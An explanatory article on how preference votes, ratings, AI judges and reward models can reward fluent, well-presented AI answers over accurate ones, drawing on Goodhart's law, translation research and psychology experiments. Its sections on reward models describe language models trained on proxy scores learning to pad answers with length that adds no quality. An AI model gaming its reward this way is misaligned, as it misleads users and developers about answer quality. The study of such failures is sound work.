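# Proxy metrics that reward fluency over accuracy in the evaluation of AI output

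## What fluency and accuracy are, and how AI answers are scored

Developers, customers and researchers judge AI systems largely by scoring the text those systems write. Accuracy is slow and expensive to check, so many scores use data that is easier to collect, such as reader preferences, star ratings or grades from another AI model. These scores can rise because an answer reads well, even when it is wrong. Researchers dispute how often this happens and how far it is a fault, since clear, well-organised writing is part of what makes an answer useful.

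LMArena is a public website that shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks them to pick the better one. In one contest, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The losing answer correctly pointed out the difference in volume. The round pan has an area of π × 4.5², about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan has an area of 9 × 13 = 117 square inches, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds about 1.8 times as much batter. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, published the pair as part of a wider attack on the site. It says the voter chose the wrong answer because it "looked more confident". That is the company's interpretation, since the vote doesn't record a reason. One example picked by a critic also doesn't show how common such votes are.

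Fluency is how smoothly and confidently a text reads, whether or not it is true. Presentation includes fluency as well as an answer's length, headings, lists, bold text, emoji and tone. Accuracy is whether the answer's claims are true and its solution correct. A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because the quality they care about is impractical or impossible to measure directly. The cake-pan vote is a proxy because the people who run the site want to know which model gives better answers, but they record which answers visitors picked. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the quality it stands for. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, so there is reason to expect votes to become a worse measure when developers start competing for them.

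### The cost of checking

A reader can see at once how well an answer is presented. To judge its accuracy, they must already know the answer, look it up or, if it is code, run it. The cake pans are an easy case because checking them takes only a pocket calculator. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they are often badly placed to check the response they are voting on.

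In a study reported in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that described the site under its original name, graduate students fact-checked both answers in a sample of contests that visitors had already voted on. (The company that runs the site has since shortened its name from LMArena to Arena; a lowercase "arena" is any public site that ranks models this way.) The students used a search engine, did not see the models' names, and took three to five minutes per pair. Visitors agreed with these expert checkers on 73 to 83 percent of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90 percent. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap is modest, so votes do carry information about quality. But every contest in the sample set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, which makes the better answer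 easier to spot than between two close rivals.

Some arenas now discard hasty votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people to compare the chatbots' answers. They counted a vote only if the voter had been on the page long enough to read both answers. Checking the answers for accuracy would take much longer.

### How answers get their scores

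**Preference votes.** On an arena, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because so many different people would probably not share one grading standard. By January 2024 their site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Each vote records a choice between two texts, which is used as a measure of the two models' relative quality.

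To turn choices into a ranking, arenas use the Bradley-Terry model. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it underlies the Elo ratings of chess. Each model has one number, its rating *r*, and the difference between two ratings fixes the chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

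The odds of winning depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the odds. Leaderboards usually multiply *r* by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and add a constant such as 1,000. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64 percent chance.

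A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. In the plain version of the rating model, this happens when each AI model's actual number of wins equals the number the ratings predict, with a tie counting as half a win. So the cake-pan vote counts as much as a vote for a correct answer would have. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a terse model that is usually right and a less reliable one that writes long, attractive answers, and point out that a single number cannot show which is better. Their remedy is style control, which adds measured differences in presentation to the formula.

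**Ratings and thumbs-up buttons** ask a person to judge one answer at a time, on a scale or with a click. The rating is meant to show how well the answer served the person who asked. With no second answer for comparison, people apply their own standards, which differ. Translation researchers met this problem early. According to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), judges struggled to tell a translation that kept "most" of the meaning from one that kept "much" of it. A thumbs-up is also often given right after reading, before the user has acted on the answer and found out whether it works.

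**Automated judges.** An automated judge is a language model that grades another model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers use one because human preferences would otherwise be very costly to obtain, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The judge's verdict stands in for a person's, which itself stands in for quality, so a preference for presentation can enter at both steps. In the fact-checking study by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge agreed with visitors on about 76 percent of pairs and with the experts on 76 to 81 percent, roughly as well as visitors and experts agreed with each other. A judge can also be given a reference answer, and then it only has to decide whether the two answers match.

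Developers train a **reward model** on preference votes to predict which answer people will prefer. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but compares single answers instead of whole chatbots. Training lowers −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that each chatbot in an arena is compared thousands of times, while each answer in reward-model data is typically compared only once. The reward model therefore has to learn from the text what preferred answers have in common, and length or bulleted lists are easier to detect than whether an answer is true.

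Reward models matter because developers use them to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already write answers, collect people's choices between pairs of those answers, and train a reward model on the choices. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model, since the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Factual accuracy affects the scores only to the extent that the people who compared the original answers noticed it.

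**Expert grading.** Experts read the answer, check it and mark it. Their mark comes closest to measuring accuracy, at least where a right answer exists; Chiang and colleagues trace most disagreement between their two experts to questions that had no right answer. Expert grading takes time and organisation. In 1992 ARPA, the US defence research agency, had panels of professional translators grade the output of machine translation systems. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) explains that the agency dropped the idea because it was very hard to find enough specialists in each language pair who could give up a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree.

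**Answer keys.** For some questions, the developers of a test know the answer in advance, and a program compares the model's final answer with the key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The share of matches is used as a measure of the model's ability in the subject. Style can do little to raise these scores, but format can lower them. In *RSI Arena*, one chatbot's benchmark results fell after a second round of training, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a form the scoring programs could read. Keys also exist only for questions with settled answers, and published questions can leak into the text that models train on. These two limits were among the reasons for building an arena. Keys can also rank models quite differently from voters. The chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten in the human vote in *RSI Arena*.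 The voters were not necessarily fooled, since skill at competition mathematics may not help much with the questions visitors ask.

### Fluency and adequacy in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have long distinguished fluency, or how well a translation reads, from adequacy, or how much of the original meaning it keeps. Adequacy is similar to accuracy, but it is judged against the source text instead of the facts.

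After ARPA gave up on expert panels, it used ordinary English speakers, who didn't need to know a foreign language. To score fluency, they judged only whether each sentence was good English, without seeing a correct translation. To score adequacy, they judged how much of the information in each short fragment of a professional translation they could find in the machine translation. White and colleagues report that thirty people made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day. Systems with similar fluency scores could differ more in adequacy. Among the French-to-English systems, IBM's Candide, which relied on statistics of language, scored 0.524 for fluency on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the best system's 0.554, but it trailed by much more on adequacy, 0.638 to 0.786.

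Later campaigns used two five-point scales. Adequacy ran from "None" to "All" of the meaning, and fluency from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) found that scores on the two scales were so closely correlated that "the distinction might be false". Agreement between judges was also poor, at 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher, at 0.37, when judges ranked whole sentences from best to worst, and ranking took 20 seconds a sentence instead of 26. The paper recommended ranking, and the field's annual competition used it as its official measure from 2008 to 2016. A ranking combines fluency and adequacy into one overall preference, much as an arena vote does.

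Then neural networks replaced the older statistical systems, and the kind of error changed. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on one type of text and tested them on another. Given the German for "Look around you", a statistical system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong because two of the words are still in German. A neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English, so a reader who doesn't know German cannot tell that it is wrong.

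In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained translation systems on medical text and tested them on law, software, subtitles and the Koran. On these unfamiliar texts, 35 percent of the neural translations were at least partly fluent but inadequate, against 4 percent of the statistical ones. On medical text the figures were 2 and 1 percent. One author did all the judging, blind, on 100 sentences per type of text, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large. It did not show up in BLEU, the standard automatic metric, which counts overlapping words with a human translation; outside medicine the two systems' average scores were 11.7 and 11.8. According to the paper, a neural translator is essentially a model of the target language, with no explicit mechanism to make it cover every part of the source, so on unfamiliar input it can produce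 fluent sentences that don't convey the source.

Readers seem to react more strongly to clumsy wording than to misleading content. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of translations, each followed by a human version for comparison. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after a clumsy translation but barely changed after a fluent but misleading one, even though readers had by then seen the correct version. The study was a pilot with one example of each type of error, and it did not test whether the misled readers understood the correction.

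With careful instructions, raters can judge fluency and accuracy separately. The raters in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) were told to ignore the quality of the English when judging meaning, and to watch for sentences that were right except for one crucial word, such as "convicted" for "acquitted". In more recent competitions, annotators mark each error separately, by type and severity. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) used those records from 2023 and 2024 to compare translation systems two at a time. In 26 to 33 percent of pairs, one system was better on fluency and the other on adequacy. The overall error score favoured the same system as adequacy in 96 percent of pairs, and the same system as fluency in 76 percent. Part of that gap arose because the systems being compared differed more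 in adequacy than in fluency. Even so, human scoring does not have to favour the more fluent text when judges must identify each mistake.

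## Theory: why a measure stops tracking what it stands for

Machine translation scores became less informative when neural systems made a new kind of error that the old measures missed. This didn't require anyone to cheat. Most theory about failing measures instead starts from cases where people have a reason to push the number up. It comes largely from economics, psychology and management research, and much of it is decades older than chatbots.

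### The original statements

Goodhart's law began as a remark about the money supply by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a target they could steer more directly, so each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a retrospective reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a few observations and no deeper analysis.

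Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that a pattern that later collapses can have been real and still have depended heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made two claims about social statistics such as crime rates and test scores. The more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples shows both effects. Police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many earlier burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. This improved the statistic but made the outcome less just. In Texarkana, companies whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions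 on the final test. Campbell still thought tests could be good indicators of achievement where teachers were aiming at general competence.

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in which the reward was wrong from the start. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of his 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones often didn't, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" User ratings of AI answers have the same weakness, because readers don't report errors they don't notice. Kerr's list of causes includes managers' fondness for simple, countable standards and the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others.

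*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) replies to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do it. An AI company that rewards readable answers while hoping for accurate ones may well want both qualities.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits in British universities. In her example of degree results, once everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the grade distinguishes less well between students, even if nobody cheats.

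People can also mistake a measure for the thing it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this *surrogation* in 2012, describing managers who act as though the measure of a strategy were the strategy itself. A manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In the researchers' experiments, bonuses made surrogation worse, but it persisted after they removed the bonuses, so greed doesn't fully explain it. Paying managers on several measures of the same strategy weakened the effect, as did letting them help choose the strategy. If the same thing happens in AI companies, a team could optimise a preference score believing that it was improving the product.

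### Four ways for answer length to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often treat as one. Answer length can illustrate all four. Suppose longer answers have so far been better on average, and someone starts using word count as a proxy for quality.

*Regressional* failure comes from error in the proxy. Some of the longest answers are long because they contain more useful information, and others because they ramble, so selecting for length picks both kinds. The selected answers will still be better than average, but by less than their length suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome. The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to discount a high score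 by the amount of error that such scores usually contain, which requires knowing roughly how large the errors are.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and what it stands for. Longer answers may well be better among those of 50 to 500 words, but at 5,000 words the extra length may be mostly repetition. One possible cause is that a simple formula fitted the ordinary cases but missed a curve that matters only at the extremes. Another is that a different process takes over past some point, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop and produces thousands of words. A discount calculated from ordinary answers does not help here, and *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

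*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the proxy directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but adding words doesn't add information. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and a language model trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better. Choosing the longer of two existing answers can still be a reasonable bet, because it may be the more informative one.

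*Adversarial* failure involves a second party with different goals. The operator of an arena wants to know which model is best, while each developer wants its own model to come first. A developer that learns that visitors favour long answers can train its model to write them. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the authorities paid a reward for dead ones. The second party can use any of the other three mechanisms, for example by padding answers or pushing their length to extremes.

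The four are hard to tell apart in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that causal failure will look much like regressional failure in its data. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't feel like part of the original law. The second objection seems historically right, since Goodhart was describing the effects of attempts at control. But regressional failure still matters for leaderboards, because the top model will tend to be overrated even if nobody has tried to game the ranking.

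### A worked example

Suppose readers give each answer a score, and the score is the sum of its accuracy and its polish, meaning the appeal of its presentation:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} + \text{polish}$$

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its accuracy and its polish. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and they are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If an answer scores 2, the best guess is that accuracy and polish each contributed half, because they contribute equally to the differences between scores. The answer's expected accuracy is therefore 1.

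Now let the variance of polish rise to 4, perhaps because some writers have started using a tool that improves their prose and others haven't. If both quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves), then

$$E[\text{accuracy} \mid \text{score}=s] = \frac{\text{Var(accuracy)}}{\text{Var(accuracy)} + \text{Var(polish)}} \times s$$

For a score of 2, this gives 1/5 × 2 = 0.4, so the same score is now much weaker evidence of accuracy. Votes also become less reliable. If a reader compares two random answers and votes for the one with the higher score, they choose the more accurate answer 75 percent of the time when polish has a variance of 1, and about 65 percent of the time when the variance is 4.

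If every answer instead gains 2 points of polish, with both variances back at 1, an answer scoring 2 is only average and has an expected accuracy of 0. A pass mark of 2 is then far too lenient. Votes between pairs of answers don't change, because both answers gain equally.

Accuracy and polish may not be independent. A careful writer might be good at both, or might neglect one to work on the other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the more general fraction

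$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

where *a* is the variance of the goal (here accuracy), *b* is the variance of the error (here polish), and *c* is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Keep the variances at 1 and 4. With a covariance of 1, which is a correlation of 0.5, an answer scoring 2 has an expected accuracy of about 0.57 instead of 0.4. Polish is then partly a sign of quality, as defenders of preference votes maintain. With a covariance of −1.5, a correlation of −0.75, expected accuracy is −0.5, and the high-scoring answer is probably worse than average.

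### Rewarding the task that is easier to measure

One reason polish might reduce accuracy is that writers have limited time. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could draw effort away from skills that tests don't measure.

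A simplified version has a writer who puts effort *p* into polish and effort *a* into checking facts. The cost of this effort to the writer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + k\,a\,p$$

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The last term means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The writer gets satisfaction *s* from each unit of either kind of work, and the employer adds a bonus *b* for each unit of polish. There is no bonus for checking, because the employer cannot observe it. The writer does more of each kind of work until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

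$$s = a + kp, \qquad s + b = p + ka$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{s}{1+k} - \frac{kb}{1-k^2}, \qquad p = \frac{s}{1+k} + \frac{b}{1-k^2}$$

The bonus raises polish and lowers checking, even though nobody in the model is dishonest or confused about what matters. When *s* = 1 and *k* = ½, a writer with no bonus puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.5 raises polish to 1.33 and cuts checking to 0.33. With a bonus of 1, the writer stops checking altogether.

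The bonus may still be worthwhile. If a unit of checking is worth *v* times as much to the employer as a unit of polish, a larger bonus raises the total value of the work only when *kv* is less than 1. With *k* = ½, the bonus lowers that value once checking is worth more than twice as much as polish. If *k* is 0, the tasks don't compete and the bonus does no harm. An employer with a rough measure of checking could reward that too, but then pay would depend partly on luck, and employees would want compensation for the risk. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, weak incentives or even a fixed salary can be better than strong incentives on the other tasks.

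A developer with thousands of preference votes and only a few fact checks is in a similar position to this employer. The comparison is loose because a language model earns no wages, and the limited resource is more likely to be the developer's own staff, data and computing time. The employer model also does not determine how strongly work on presentation competes with work on accuracy. Some changes, such as explaining each step more clearly, might improve both.

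### Good writing as a costly signal

Readers can have good reason to treat polished writing as a sign of competence. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows when such a sign is reliable. In the model, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but employers cannot see which applicants are which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the standard then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worth it for the more productive workers if *y* is less than 2, but for the less productive workers only if *y* is less than 1. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

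Before language models, a clear and well-organised report could work in much the same way, because people who understood the subject could write one with less effort. If a writing tool made this ten times easier for everyone, a standard between 10 and 20 would separate the groups again in Spence's arithmetic. But employers cannot ask for ten times as much polish, because prose can only get so polished. If the tool makes good writing equally easy for both groups, no standard works, and employers who cannot find another signal will offer everyone the average wage. Researchers have since tested this prediction on job applications.

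This fits Steele's reading of Goodhart's law. The link between good writing and competence was real, but it depended on the conditions in which people wrote. A language model can write equally smooth sentences about subjects on which it is reliable and subjects on which it isn't. Readers who learned from human writers to treat good writing as a sign of competence may continue to do so. Signals that remain harder for a less capable system to produce, such as code that passes a demanding set of tests, don't become less informative in this way.

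### When optimising a proxy helps, stalls or harms

Goodhart's law in its popular form makes no exceptions, but mathematical work has found many. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same kind of sum as the worked example: a measure equals the goal plus an error. They then ask what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter, from the top tenth of candidates by the measure to the top hundredth and beyond. The outcome depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, which means how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a normal distribution they become rare very quickly. Under a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are unusual but still turn up. These are the main results when the goal and the error are independent:

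| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, although the measure very slowly loses its ability to rank the top candidates |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates |
| Power law with the thicker tail | Power law | The measure remains an excellent guide |
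| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among the top candidates, a higher measure goes with a lower goal |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. The third row may be the most relevant to factual questions, because an answer cannot be more than completely correct. If a few answers are extraordinarily appealing, they will get the highest scores but be no more accurate than answers picked at random.

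Even when a measure correlates highly with its goal, selecting only the top scorers can be unsafe. When errors have heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 is only enough to safely select roughly the top half of candidates. A correlation of 0.99 is enough for about the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. The danger is far smaller with normal errors, for which their approximation puts the limit at a correlation of 0.99 near one candidate in 50 billion.

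The paper also simulates a simple recommendation system. Users gradually came to like whatever the system had shown them, and the measure of user satisfaction underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 randomly chosen versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. The paper doesn't present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can correlate well with its target overall and still give its highest score to a very poor option.

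Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, even though the goal's correlation with the measure among the top candidates falls towards zero. They call this the *benign* case. They also construct a harmful case, in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavy tails are not always worse. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as another central question in this research. Causality matters for AI because developers don't only select from a fixed pool of answers. Training changes the pool, and experiments with reward models have measured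 how scores and quality diverge as the pool changes.

### How general the problem is, and how large

In 2023 Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza proposed that all these effects share one mechanism, which they called proxy failure. Their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* covers any system, including biological ones, that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others on an imperfect proxy. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail is using it as a proxy for his fitness, and the brain's dopamine signals can be a proxy for what is good for the animal. They argued that every such system is under pressure that tends to make the proxy worse, but that the failure is often only partial because other forces limit it. For example, a peacock with too large a tail may not survive to breed.

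The journal published replies from other researchers alongside the article. Heather Browning extended the idea to measures of animal welfare. Wendy Higgins and colleagues applied it to measurement in psychology and described a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to read and how faithfully it represents its target. Preference votes are an extreme case of an easy-to-read proxy, since they reduce a comparison of two answers to one click.

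The same tendency appears in peacocks, banks and schools, which is a reason to look for it in AI evaluation, but we can't infer the size of the effect there from those cases. The size depends on how much AI answers vary in polish compared with accuracy, whether the two are correlated, how much weight readers give to each, and how strongly developers optimize for the resulting score. In the worked example, changing two of these quantities moved the expected accuracy of the same high-scoring answer from 1.0 to −0.5. The equations also treat all polish as error, but how much of it should count as error depends on what the score is for. Researchers have to estimate the other quantities by observing which answers readers choose and checking whether those answers are right.

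## Experiments: how readers judge fluent and formatted answers

Decades before chatbots, psychologists were using trivia statements, lectures, essays and courtroom testimony to measure how much presentation sways people's judgment. Their experiments give reason to expect that a fluent answer will seem true, and show when that advantage shrinks or reverses.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

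Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background, and asked whether each one was true. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so readers seem to have treated ease of reading as a sign of truth.

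Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and psychologists have studied it far more. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations depending on the comparison. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement is rated truer than a similar new one a little over 60 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent. This figure may not hold for legibility or good prose. Most of the studies also used obscure trivia, where readers have little else to go on. But knowing the facts gives only partial protection, since Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted things the participants knew.

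People can unlearn the habit of believing statements because they are easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Christian Unkelbach gave participants feedback on a series of statements in which the easy-to-read ones were mostly false. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. So readers apparently learn from experience whether easy-to-read statements tend to be true or false.

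Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that relying on fluency to judge truth is usually reasonable, and used Bayes' rule to work out when. For repeated statements, it is reasonable if most of what a person has heard before is true. Similar reasoning applies to well-written text. Suppose 60 of every 100 statements a reader meets are true, and that 70 percent of the true ones but only 40 percent of the false ones read smoothly. Then 42 true and 16 false statements read smoothly, so a smooth statement has a 72 percent chance of being true, compared with 60 percent for statements in general. If false statements start to read as smoothly as true ones, 28 of them read smoothly instead of 16, the chance drops back to 60 percent, and smoothness no longer helps the reader tell true statements from false ones.

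### Lectures, long words and confident advisers

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to groups of professional educators as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on mathematics and human behaviour. He spoke about game theory in the training of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. The researchers coached him to be warm and funny, and to fill the talk with invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions. The 55 people who saw him, live or on video, gave mostly favourable ratings, and one of them claimed to have read his publications. The study didn't include a lecture with real content for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the audience would have liked one more.

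In later experiments, researchers filmed lectures that varied separately in how expressively the lecturer spoke and how much material the lecture covered, then gave students a test and a rating form. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and concluded that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test results, while the reverse was true of the amount of material covered. This pattern makes ratings a poor proxy for learning.

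The audiences may not have been fooled. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students and got the same favourable ratings. When asked directly, the students said on the whole that they hadn't learned anything, though they had enjoyed the lecture. Other audiences do misjudge what they have learned. In a 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues, students watched a short video about the genetics of calico cats, in which the speaker was either fluent and upright or slumped over her notes. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

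Sounding impressive can also backfire if it makes the text harder to read. Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) took application essays for a graduate course in English literature and replaced words with the longest alternatives in a word processor's thesaurus. Readers became less willing to admit the applicant as the words got longer. In another experiment, readers saw one of two translations of a passage by Descartes, and those who read the more complicated one thought its author was less intelligent. An awkward font had a similar effect. But when the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers allowed for it and even rated the author as more intelligent. Oppenheimer asked readers to judge the author, not whether they believed the claims. Still, the results suggest that readers are responding to how easy the text is to read, and that dense or ornate prose shouldn't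 get the same benefit.

Confidence can also reduce credibility when people learn that a claim was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors assess two witnesses, one certain of everything and one who admitted being unsure about a minor detail. The jurors at first found the certain witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had got the detail wrong, they found the unsure one more credible. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found the same penalty for confident advisers who turned out to be inaccurate. But when information about an adviser's accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or not. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying that information. Someone comparing two chatbot answers usually gets no feedback on accuracy before choosing, so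 this penalty is likely to be weak when they vote for the answer they prefer.

### Preferring, believing and failing to notice

Dr Fox's later audiences liked a lecture without believing that they had learned from it. Readers can also like an AI answer without believing it, and experimenters have measured at least three outcomes. A reader may *prefer* a wrong answer, choosing it or rating it highly, perhaps knowing it is wrong. A reader may *believe* it, thinking it probably true or acting on it. A reader may also *fail to notice* an error in it.

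Spotting errors, preferring an answer and relying on it don't always go together. Someone can miss an error in a dull answer and still vote for its rival, or doubt an answer and use it anyway because checking is too much trouble. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes a related distinction between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so researchers have often had to guess what people thought of an answer from their final decision.

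### Choosing an answer known to be false

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tried to isolate preference by telling people what was false. They recruited 300 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and split them across four experiments. Each person chose between two ChatGPT answers five times. In two of the experiments, with 151 participants in total, the questions were about events too recent for the model to know about. One answer acknowledged this, the other confidently gave false information, and the instructions explained the difference. These participants chose the false answer 69 percent of the time.

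In one of these two experiments, participants then had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. People who had chosen the false answer judged the sentence correctly 85 percent of the time, so most of them seem to have preferred that answer without being deceived by it.

It is less clear why participants preferred the false answer. Nothing depended on their choice, and they earned 50 cents each for about three minutes' work, so they may have picked the text that looked more like a proper answer. Participants in the same experiment rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. The researchers liken this to people who say they value healthy food and then choose junk food. The result also came mostly from people with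 bachelor's degrees, who made about seven-eighths of the choices in that experiment and took the false answer 76 percent of the time. The other participants chose the admission of ignorance in 46 of 54 cases, but at five choices each, that is only about eleven people.

In the other two experiments, participants chose between a plain-text answer and a version with true statements in bold with underlining and false ones crossed out in grey. When they only had to choose, they picked the plain version 60 percent of the time. When they knew they would then be asked about the truth of a sentence, the split was 51 to 49. Participants commented that the marked version was more convenient for checking facts and the plain one looked neater. They chose the marked version more often when they had a use for it, which suggests that preferences collected from people with nothing at stake will understate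 how much accuracy matters to someone who needs it.

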